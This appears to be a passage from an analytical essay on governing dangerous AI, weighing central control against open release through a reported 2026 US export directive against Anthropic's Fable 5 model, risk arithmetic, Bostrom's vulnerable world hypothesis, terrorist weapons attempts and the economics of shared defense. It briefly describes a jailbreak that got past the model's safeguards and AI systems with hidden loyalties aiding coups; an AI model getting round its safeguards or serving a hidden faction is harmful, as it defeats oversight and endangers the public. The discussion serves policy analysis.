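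This is a more serious objection to central control than theft is, because some forms of control deliberately create the danger. A government that confined the strongest AI to a single national project would give a few people exclusive access to it. The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* include rules against using AI to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that no single one could carry out a coup. These measures require several powerful organizations that can check one another and someone to enforce the rules, but they don't require making every capability available to everyone.

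### Abuse by the rightful holders

Central control can be abused even without a break-in or a change of leadership. The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is a possible example. The department wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they failed to agree, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply chain risk.

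*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before given an American business that label. It barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models, and defense contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

The government had a reasonable case for switching suppliers, since a private company would otherwise decide which lawful military operations it could support. But it could have simply canceled the contract. By applying the label, the government also affected Anthropic's dealings with other companies and treated a disagreement about terms as a security threat, which looks more like punishment than protection. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the label as a worrying example of governments controlling what AI companies can offer.

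### The directive of June 12, 2026

A few months later, the government used a different power against the same company. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing flaws in important software before criminals do. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release of Fable several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

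Some officials were already uneasy. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would receive the earlier Mythos model, but the company then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

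Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Fable. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

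The two sides describe June 12 differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

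The letter required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The letter did not order a complete shutdown, but Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and the letter also covered its own foreign employees. The letter was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

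Officials justified the order by saying that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for attacks. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also links the order to concerns that China might get hold of the model, and notes that China could copy it by distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). A senior official called the controls a last resort, according to a report quoted by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

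An official also told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. The official applied the stopgap argument, saying that any model that did would have to go through the administration so the government could make sure its national security systems were hardened enough.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic disputed the evidence, saying that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. As far as Anthropic could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, and had revealed a few minor, already known ones. It added that no safeguard in the industry resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent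 process.

Later tests supported its account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, as Fable had. If these results are right, the order did not keep these capabilities from attackers, who could have used a Chinese model such as Kimi instead.

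Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

Access returned in stages. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by June 16. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order.

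By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming. The company promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. One proposed criterion is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools that are already available. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on that criterion.

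The order also took tools away from defenders. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and Mozilla had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Losing such tools directly sets back hardening, and a government should weigh that when it restricts a model that can be used for both attack and defense.

It is harder to say whether the order was abuse or error. The administration had already punished Anthropic once, and it acted against one company on evidence it would not put in writing. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the NSA had separate concerns, and the government lifted the order in less than three weeks. These facts fit a hasty mistake better than revenge. Still, outsiders can't tell the two apart when an order gives no reasons, because a government that wanted revenge could issue the same letter.

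The legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Fortune that the letter relied on powers that were never meant for publicly available AI systems. Even so, one person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government now had a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to defy the White House. Such a threat can work like a licensing law without the appeals and published standards a law could provide.

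### Errors in both directions

Kapoor and Narayanan describe a longer-lasting case of too much restriction. The US government once limited exports of encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals hide their communications, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of these limits, and the once-restricted technology became one of the internet's most useful defenses and the basis of online banking and shopping.

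A controller can also make the opposite mistake and leak something it meant to protect. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune was the first to report that Mythos existed, because a security lapse left details about the model in a publicly accessible database. The lapse exposed information about the model, not the model itself, so nobody could have used it in an attack.

Central control makes it easier to undo a mistaken release. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving the government's letter. If it had published the weights, no order could have withdrawn the model.

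### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Suppose that a system of control has the same chance p of failing each year, whatever happened before. The chance that it fails at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a central controller has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once is about 1 percent over six months, 10 percent over five years, 45 percent over 30 years and 87 percent over a century. To keep the 30-year risk below 5 percent, the yearly risk would have to be under 0.17 percent, or about one failure in 600 years.

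The 2 percent figure is only an illustration, and the true risk could be lower. If the risk of a terrorist group getting an atomic bomb had been 2 percent a year, the chance of it not happening in the past 81 years would have been about 19 percent. The fact that it hasn't happened is therefore weak evidence that people can keep the yearly risk below 2 percent for nuclear weapons. AI may be harder to control, because a file is easier to steal and copy than uranium.

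Long duration is a problem mainly under the case-by-case reading, where some controls stay in place indefinitely. Under the stopgap reading, a control that lasts six months has little time to fail. Even over Buterin's five years, the risk of failure would be only about one in ten at this rate. But a government that has set up temporary controls may keep them afterward, and then the longer calculation applies.

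Eliminating one kind of failure still leaves the risk from the others. If theft, capture, abuse and error each have a 0.5 percent chance of happening per year, the total risk is about 2 percent per year, or 45 percent over 30 years. Eliminating theft would lower the 30-year risk to 36 percent. These failures also differ in how much damage they do. A thief who steals a model that others will match in six months gains a six-month head start, while the effects of a coup could last for generations.

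### Is spreading the capability any safer?

Supporters of control can reply that a few sites are easier to guard than many. They are right about theft, since a thief needs only one copy. If ten companies hold the same weights and each has a 2 percent yearly chance of having them stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft is about 18 percent. Wider access creates the same problem. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the organizations using Mythos Preview probably had access to it, and that every addition made a leak more likely. But each of those organizations could also use the model to fix its own software, so a controller who wants to strengthen defenses has to accept some extra risk of theft.

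Supporters of central control can also point out that open release guarantees criminals access to a model that control might have kept from them. Even if thieves eventually steal the model, control will have kept it from most attackers for a while. The risk of theft is therefore a reason not to depend on control alone, but it isn't a reason to publish the model. The case for control weakens if people trust it so much that they neglect their defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could then do more damage than a gradual spread would have done.

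Open release prevents one group from having a powerful capability that nobody else has, which is the condition that makes capture of a central controller so dangerous. This is the strongest argument for spreading power, though a few competing laboratories might be enough to prevent a monopoly. Open release would not prevent abuse. A government can use freely available AI to spy on its citizens, and criminals can use it to defraud them. Separate defenders can also fail together if they have all bought a product with the same flaw.

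### What dividing control would cure

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes a choice between trusting companies with large commercial interests and trusting governments that may decide in secret. A third option is to require several bodies to agree before anyone can use or restrict a dangerous capability, as Buterin proposes for his hardware pause.

Suppose that three bodies each have a 5 percent chance of being in the wrong hands in a given year, and that these chances are independent. If any two must agree to act, the chance that a faction controls enough of them is 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single body acting alone. If all three must agree, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,000, but then any one body can block a necessary decision, and the chance that at least one is in the wrong hands is 14 percent. A two-of-three rule protects reasonably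 well against both misuse and obstruction.

Dividing control is therefore a good remedy for capture and abuse, provided that the bodies are independent. Several American officials took part in the June dispute, including the Treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director, but they all answered to the same president, so having all three sign the order would have added little protection. A court, a legislature or a foreign government would have been a better check. The bodies could also lose their independence if they all took advice from the same AI system and that system had a hidden loyalty.

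Dividing control among several bodies protects against error only when they do not all make the same mistake. If a second body had been required to confirm the June order, it could have tested whether weaker models found the same flaws, as Anthropic later did. A real emergency may not leave time for review, but a government could let an order take effect at once and expire after a few days unless an independent body confirmed it. Shared mistakes are harder to catch. Many national health agencies were independent of the World Health Organization but still shared its early doubts that Covid spreads through the air.

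Dividing control among several bodies does not eliminate the risk of theft, and it raises that risk if each body keeps its own copy of the weights. Engineers can store the weights in encrypted pieces so that no single body has a usable copy. But a data center normally has to put the pieces together to run the model, so thieves can still attack the data center.

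## How reliable must defenses be when many people can attack?

A defense that stops 99 percent of attacks is still likely to fail at least once if enough people attack, just as a central controller with a 2 percent yearly chance of failure is likely to fail eventually.

The same formula applies, with attackers in place of years. If N people each attack once in a year, and each has the same chance f of getting through whatever happens to the others, they all fail with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

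1 − (1 − f)^N

If each attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, 100 attacks have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. To keep the chance of any success in a year at 1 percent, defenders would need to reduce each attack's chance to about 1 in 10,000 if there are 100 attempts a year, and to about 1 in a million if there are 10,000.

### When the average loss is the wrong measure

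Defenses against many crimes don't need to be that good. Suppose criminals send companies 10,000 fake invoices a year, and the companies pay 1 percent of them, at an average of $20,000 each. They lose $2 million a year. If better training cuts the rate to 0.1 percent, the companies still pay ten fake invoices a year, but the training is a great success because it saves them $1.8 million annually.

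If each of the 10,000 attempts could start a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people, a success rate of 1 percent makes a catastrophe practically certain. After the same tenfold improvement, the chance of at least one success is still 99.995 percent. Better defenses make little difference until the expected number of successes, N × f, falls to about one. Below that, every further tenfold improvement cuts the risk almost tenfold. Hardening against fraud therefore reduces losses from the start, while defenses that only block attacks on civilization help little until they stop nearly all attempts.

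Defenders can avoid this problem if they make each successful attack less harmful. If clean air and fast tests kept infected people from infecting more than one other person on average, as Buterin hopes, an outbreak would die out. A hundred releases would then cause a hundred local disasters, and the average loss would again be a sensible measure. Such defenses could be adequate even if they let through more than one attempt in a million.

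Defenders also need to measure how reliable their defenses are. To be 95 percent confident that f is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. A software company can run that many automated attacks on a copy of its product, but a city can't run that many realistic tests of its air filters.

### Independent and correlated layers

Defenders can lower f, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by combining several mediocre defenses. If three layers each stop 95 percent of what reaches them, and they fail independently, an attacker gets past all three with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.2 percent.

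The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a company's mail filter, login system and backups all run on the same operating system, and in 1 percent of attempts the attacker exploits a flaw in that system that defeats all three. Over 100 attempts, that flaw alone creates a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A fourth layer on the same operating system would hardly change the figure, but one that lacks the flaw and stops 95 percent of what reaches it would lower the total risk to about 5 percent. Defenders should therefore buy a different kind of protection before buying more of the same.

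Attempts can also succeed or fail together. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw exists that lets every attacker in, and that they all know about it. With 100 attackers, an average of one per year still gets in, but all the successes fall in about one year out of 100. If a single success is catastrophic, this clustering is much better, because the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 percent instead of the 63 percent it would be if the attempts were independent. For ransomware, clustering is probably worse, since repair crews can cope with one victim a year more easily than with a hundred at once.

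A similar calculation applies across different kinds of threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about speeding up defensive technology because defenses would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If five independent threats each had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9 percent a year. The paper grants that speeding up defenses could still prevent some catastrophes. Its objection therefore counts much less against the case-by-case reading, which relies on hardening only where it works, than against the replacement reading. Toner likewise doubts that society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years.

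### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has not drawn one because it has been lucky, and he points out that nobody can un-invent a technology.

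Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

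He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out |
| 2b | Very many people have reasons to do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
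| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause a catastrophe by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

The formula for the probability of at least one success fits Type 1 best. Even there, the required reliability depends on how many successes it takes to devastate civilization. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and expects most cities to survive in such a world. He also imagines a pathogen that is equally hard to make but kills billions after a single release, and expects civilization to fall within a few years. A defense that stopped 99 percent of attempts would save most cities from the bombs, but if a hundred groups tried to release the pathogen, at least one would probably succeed.

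Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic and would be a disaster, though he favors avoiding some especially dangerous research. He also thinks changing people's motives would help surprisingly little, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one member of that group or a million, so he spreads his guess evenly over several powers of ten. Halving the group changes its size by less than a third of one power of ten, which is a small part of that range.

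That leaves preventive policing and global governance. If a technology let any individual destroy a city, police would have to catch people while they were still preparing, rather than punish them afterward. And if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to police its own people would endanger everyone, so global governance would have to compel every country to take part. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear while AI watched for suspicious behavior. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

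He chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots and that a world government could become a single point of failure. He presents the hypothesis as one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, to be weighed against other considerations. Because warning of a new danger might come only days ahead, while a surveillance system takes years to build, he considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. Until it was needed, the system would be exposed to the same theft, capture and abuse as any other central power.

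In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends once people can affordably keep the dangerous technology from doing unacceptable damage, so defense could end it. He wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they address, which is close to Buterin's program. But he thinks this will not be enough if destructive technologies still have the advantage over protective ones when both are fully developed.

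### Objections to the hypothesis

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that excellent vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems would protect against an engineered pandemic without surveillance if they were cheap enough. He suggests that against a virus that costs the attacker $5 per infection, society might need a vaccine at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents each. One critic replied that Bostrom had defined a Type 1 vulnerability as a technology that devastates civilization by default, so anyone who expects masks to be enough is denying that the technology fits that definition. Another pointed out that a defense has to be deployed as well as invented. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once in one place, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere before the attack.

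The first reply is correct by definition, but it makes the hypothesis less useful as an argument against hardening. Nobody can tell from the definition which real technologies are black balls, and whether a technology is one depends partly on the defenses people have built. Nielsen (2023) makes a related point in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He once thought that the laws of physics settled whether easy, civilization-ending "recipes for ruin" existed. He now thinks that circumstances matter too, because whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems already handle it. He suggests comparing Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governments stay as they are. He sees many possible positions between the two.

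In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that individuals and small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend either. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the trend is obvious, but it is weak evidence about AI that can teach expert skills, which did not exist in 2018. In hacking, at least, some attacks have clearly become cheaper, as the $1,000 Firefox experiment showed, though browser attacks are far less harmful than mass killing.

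Other critics worry that the countermeasures would themselves do harm. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that treating every possible future danger as a security threat can justify unlimited emergency powers. They fear that a small security elite would then pursue its own interests in the name of humanity. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, expects totalitarian rule to enlarge the apocalyptic residual by radicalizing people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel isn't evidence of how common such radicalization is, but the possibility matters for the formula, because surveillance that catches half of all attackers leaves just as many at large if it also doubles their number.

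### How many people would try?

All these calculations depend on N. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data. The known attempts are far fewer. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, there are only two known non-state attempts to make and spread biological weapons through the air or to use anthrax. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made one, and the other was the 2001 mailing of anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people.

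Aum's leader wanted to hasten the apocalypse. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had studied virology at the doctoral level. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), whose *Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, estimate that the cult produced 450 metric tons of liquid that was supposed to contain a deadly toxin. In 1990, members sprayed large amounts of it from trucks near targets including two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police didn't notice. A later attempt with anthrax also failed, most likely because the cult had only a harmless vaccine strain.

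Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation, given at the launch of his study, that a trained chemist can follow a recipe but biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

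Other groups managed less. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, recounts that al Qaeda gave its biological work to a man experienced in testing blood and urine, who achieved nothing. In 2015 the Islamic State controlled the large city of Mosul and had plenty of income, but the mustard gas it made was of poor quality and reportedly killed nobody. Leitenberg rated the threat from terrorists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as very low. He also criticized official studies that modeled how a high-quality biological agent would drift over a city but did not examine who could make one.

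This record is good evidence that serious attempts have been rare, but much weaker evidence of how likely each was to succeed. Even if each of the two biological efforts that Bleek counts had a 50 percent chance of causing mass deaths, there was a one in four chance that both would fail. The record also predates AI that can help with laboratory work.

The number of attempts is roughly the number of people willing to attack times the share of them who are able to. Suppose that 8,000 people want to cause a pandemic and that 1 in 10,000 of them can make a serious attempt in a given year. They would make an average of 0.8 attempts a year, and defenses could let through 1 attempt in 80 while keeping the yearly risk at 1 percent. If AI raised the able share to 1 in 100 and the number of willing people stayed the same, there would be 80 attempts a year. Defenses could then let through only 1 in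 8,000, so they would have to fail a hundred times less often.

People with the necessary skills may also be less willing than others to attack, since they usually have careers and colleagues to lose. The anthrax letters are an exception, which Leitenberg attributes to a highly trained researcher at the leading American biodefense laboratory. AI could weaken the protection that comes from having few people who are both skilled and willing, because someone who wants to kill would no longer need years of training alongside colleagues who don't share that aim.

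AI could also raise the chance that an attempt succeeds. Bleek argues that Aum would almost certainly have failed even with a dangerous strain. Its members would still have had to grow the strain, avoid infecting themselves and spread it effectively. These difficulties protect society like layers of defense, and a good AI adviser could help with several at once. If it doubled an attacker's chance of success at each of four steps, the overall chance would rise sixteenfold. Toner notes that OpenAI had already described its Deep Research tool as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

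Hacking differs from engineered pandemics, which very few people have been willing to attempt but where a single success could be catastrophic. Many people are already willing to hack, but most criminals who do so want money, which gives them a reason to keep their victims in business and limits most of the harm. Bostrom suspects that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than are willing to hack.

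### Deterrence, detection and learning

Deterrence lowers N by persuading willing people not to try. It probably works best on groups that have something to lose. Leitenberg expected neither Hezbollah nor Hamas to pursue biological weapons, although both were militarily strong and well organized at the time. Deterrence does not work on people who are happy to die. Difficulty can also discourage attackers. After repeated failures, Aum's leader concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Hardening can therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as their chance of success, if attackers know about it.

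Detection lowers N, the number of attempts, by stopping plots before anyone attacks. If police stop 90 percent of plots, 80 attempts a year become 8, and defenses can let through 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 8,000 for the same risk. In this calculation, detection reduces risk as much as a tenfold improvement in every vaccine, filter and mask. It requires a public authority, but that authority does not have to control AI models, and it can monitor purchases of dangerous materials rather than everyone.

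Police disrupted Aum's weapons work without knowing about it. In 1990, they arrested three of its leaders for land fraud. According to Bleek, the cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not revive the biological work until 1992. The police also missed a clear warning in 1993, when the cult sprayed its anthrax mixture from a roof and neighbors complained about the smell. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

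Learning makes repeated attempts more dangerous than the basic formula implies, because f rises as attackers correct their mistakes. Fox News quotes Danzig and his co-authors: "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". Suppose a group's first attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the chance doubles with each attempt. After ten attempts, the total chance of success is about 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent without learning.

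Trial and error also gives the police more chances to catch the group. If the same group has a 50 percent chance of getting caught after each failed attempt, its chance of success over ten attempts falls from 10 percent back to about 0.1 percent. Each failure still doubles the group's chance of succeeding on the next attempt, but halving the chance that it is still free to try offsets this. The danger grows quickly when nobody investigates the failures, as happened in Tokyo.

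Hackers can often learn without taking this risk. They can install the software they want to attack on their own computer, let an AI system try thousands of attacks on it, and target a real victim only when one works. The victim may then face only one attempt, which is likely to succeed, and the police have no earlier failures to investigate.

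## When does one weak defender undo the work of the others?

An attacker who breaks into one computer may be able to damage only that computer, or may be able to move from it to every other machine, in which case the other defenders' precautions are worth little. The outcome depends on how the separate defenders' efforts combine.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three rules for how individual efforts combine. Protection can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts (a summation good), on the smallest effort (a weakest-link good) or on the largest (a best-shot good). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a walled city. Under the summation rule, all the builders strengthen a single wall, and only their total work matters. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over its lowest point. Under the best-shot rule,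 the city has several walls and only the highest matters. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) retells Hirshleifer's own weakest-link example, in which a dike surrounds a circular island and the sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest.

Few real protections fit one rule exactly. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes a range of cases between the sum and the minimum. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, give each a weight and add them up:

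X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it is a pure weakest link. Arce and Sandler call a good "weaker-link" when the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count, and "better-shot" when the largest matters most.

### Ten defenders acting alone

Varian's model shows how much protection people provide under each rule if nobody coordinates them. A defender puts in effort x, at a cost of c per unit, and gains v if the system works. The efforts combine into F, by whichever rule applies, and P(F) is the chance that the system works. The defender's expected payoff is

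P(F)v − cx

More effort always raises P, but by less and less. A defender therefore adds effort until any more would not be worth it. The group is in a Nash equilibrium when no defender can do better by changing only their own effort. The social optimum is the set of efforts that gives the group the largest total payoff.

Suppose ten defenders each value success at 1, their costs per unit of effort are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, and P = 1 − e^(−F). The gain in P per unit of extra effort is then e^(−F), which is also the chance that the system fails. So a defender acting alone stops adding effort once the chance of failure falls to its own cost per unit.

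Under the sum rule, the defender with the lowest cost, 0.1, keeps working until the chance of failure is 10 percent. The other nine would have stopped earlier, so they free ride, meaning that they contribute nothing and enjoy the protection this defender provides. But success is worth 10 to the group, so the group would want this defender to continue until the chance of failure was 1 percent.

Under the weakest-link rule, protection rises only if all ten defenders raise their efforts together. The defender with a cost of 0.5 stops when the chance of failure is 50 percent, and the others gain nothing by going further. For the group, one more unit of protection costs 3, the sum of the ten costs, and is worth adding until the chance of failure falls to 30 percent.

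| Rule | Reliability when each acts alone | Reliability at the social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 90% | 99% |
| Weakest link | 50% at most | 70% |
| Best shot | 90% if the cheapest defender does the work | 99% |

Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the sum case, but its outcome can be worse. If the defender with a cost of about 0.32 has already made the system 68 percent reliable, the lowest-cost defender would add to that work under the sum rule. Under the best-shot rule, the lowest-cost defender would have to start from nothing, and would gain slightly more by doing nothing. The group can then remain at 68 percent reliability instead of 90, with a higher-cost defender doing the work.

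Protection is poor under the weakest-link rule mainly because every improvement requires effort from all ten defenders. Free riding matters less. Selfish behavior makes failures less than twice as common as at the social optimum, compared with ten times as common under the sum rule (10 percent instead of 1). Varian finds that if the ten had identical costs, their selfish choice under the weakest-link rule could match the social optimum exactly, however many defenders there were.

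When defenders have unequal costs, going from 50 to 70 percent reliability would leave the three with the highest costs worse off, because their extra effort would cost them more than the extra safety is worth to them. The other seven would gain enough to compensate them, but without compensation or compulsion, the three have no reason to agree.

### Why new members help one group and hurt another

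Reliability depends on the lowest cost in the group under the sum rule and on the highest cost under the weakest-link rule. A larger and more varied group is likely to include members with more extreme costs, both low and high. Varian concludes that adding members makes a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule.

Suppose each member's cost is a random number between 0.1 and 0.5. A single defender then provides 70 percent reliability on average. With ten members, the average is 86 percent under the sum rule and 54 percent under the weakest-link rule. With a hundred members, the averages are 90 and 50 percent. If someone joins whose cost is 1 or more, that person does nothing, and reliability falls to zero under the weakest-link rule but stays the same under the sum rule.

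A policy of hardening everything has to include defenders for whom defense is very expensive, such as a small hospital with no security staff.

Fifty percent is the best that the ten can reach by acting alone, and they may end up with less. Each member does best to match the level they expect from the others, anywhere from zero to 50 percent. In *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) added a private alternative, such as keeping backups, which limits a person's own loss whatever the others do. In their model, a very small chance that any one member will drop out is enough to make a large group give up on shared protection and rely on backups instead. If each member has a 1 percent chance of dropping out, the chance that at least one does is 10 percent in a group of ten but 99 percent in a group of 500.

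Visible commitments help with this. Varian shows that a weakest-link pair will reach the best level available to them if one defender moves first and the other can see the first one's effort, because the first knows that the second will match any effort up to the second's own limit. Under the sum rule, moving in turn can lower reliability. If the cheapest defender in the example moved first and only the next cheapest followed, the first would do nothing and leave the work to the second, and reliability would fall from 90 to 86 percent.

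### Who should pay when the system fails?

One defender may gain the most from security while another can provide it more cheaply. Suppose a bank values a secure program at 10 and pays 0.5 per unit of effort, while the program's developer values security at 1 and pays 0.1. Under the sum rule, the bank does all the work, achieving 95 percent reliability and spending about 1.5. If the developer had to pay for the bank's losses as well as its own, it would achieve 99 percent and spend less than 0.5. Varian therefore recommends that, under the sum rule, whoever can prevent failure most cheaply should bear its full cost.

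One way to do that is strict liability, which makes a party pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The bank would then receive full compensation for any failure, so it would stop spending on security. Under the sum rule this does no harm, because the software company should be doing the work anyway.

A party that knows it will receive full compensation has no reason to be careful, and under the weakest-link rule, one careless party wastes the care of all the others. Varian concludes that strict liability does not in general produce the right level of effort for a weakest-link good. He recommends a negligence rule instead, under which a court sets a standard of due care. Anyone who meets the standard owes nothing if the system fails, and anyone who falls short pays the others' losses.

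In the example with ten defenders, the court would set the standard at the effort that gives 70 percent reliability. If the other nine met it, the defender with the highest cost would too, because it would otherwise have to pay for losses worth 9 whenever the system failed. The standard also lets each defender know what to expect of the others, which makes the group less likely to settle on doing nothing.

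The rule works only if the court knows roughly what security costs each kind of defender and what it achieves. The rule also gives little incentive to an organization that could not pay for the damage. Someone with authority over all the defenders has to set the standard, so strengthening a weakest-link system depends on a central decision, though not one about who may use AI.

### When the attacker responds

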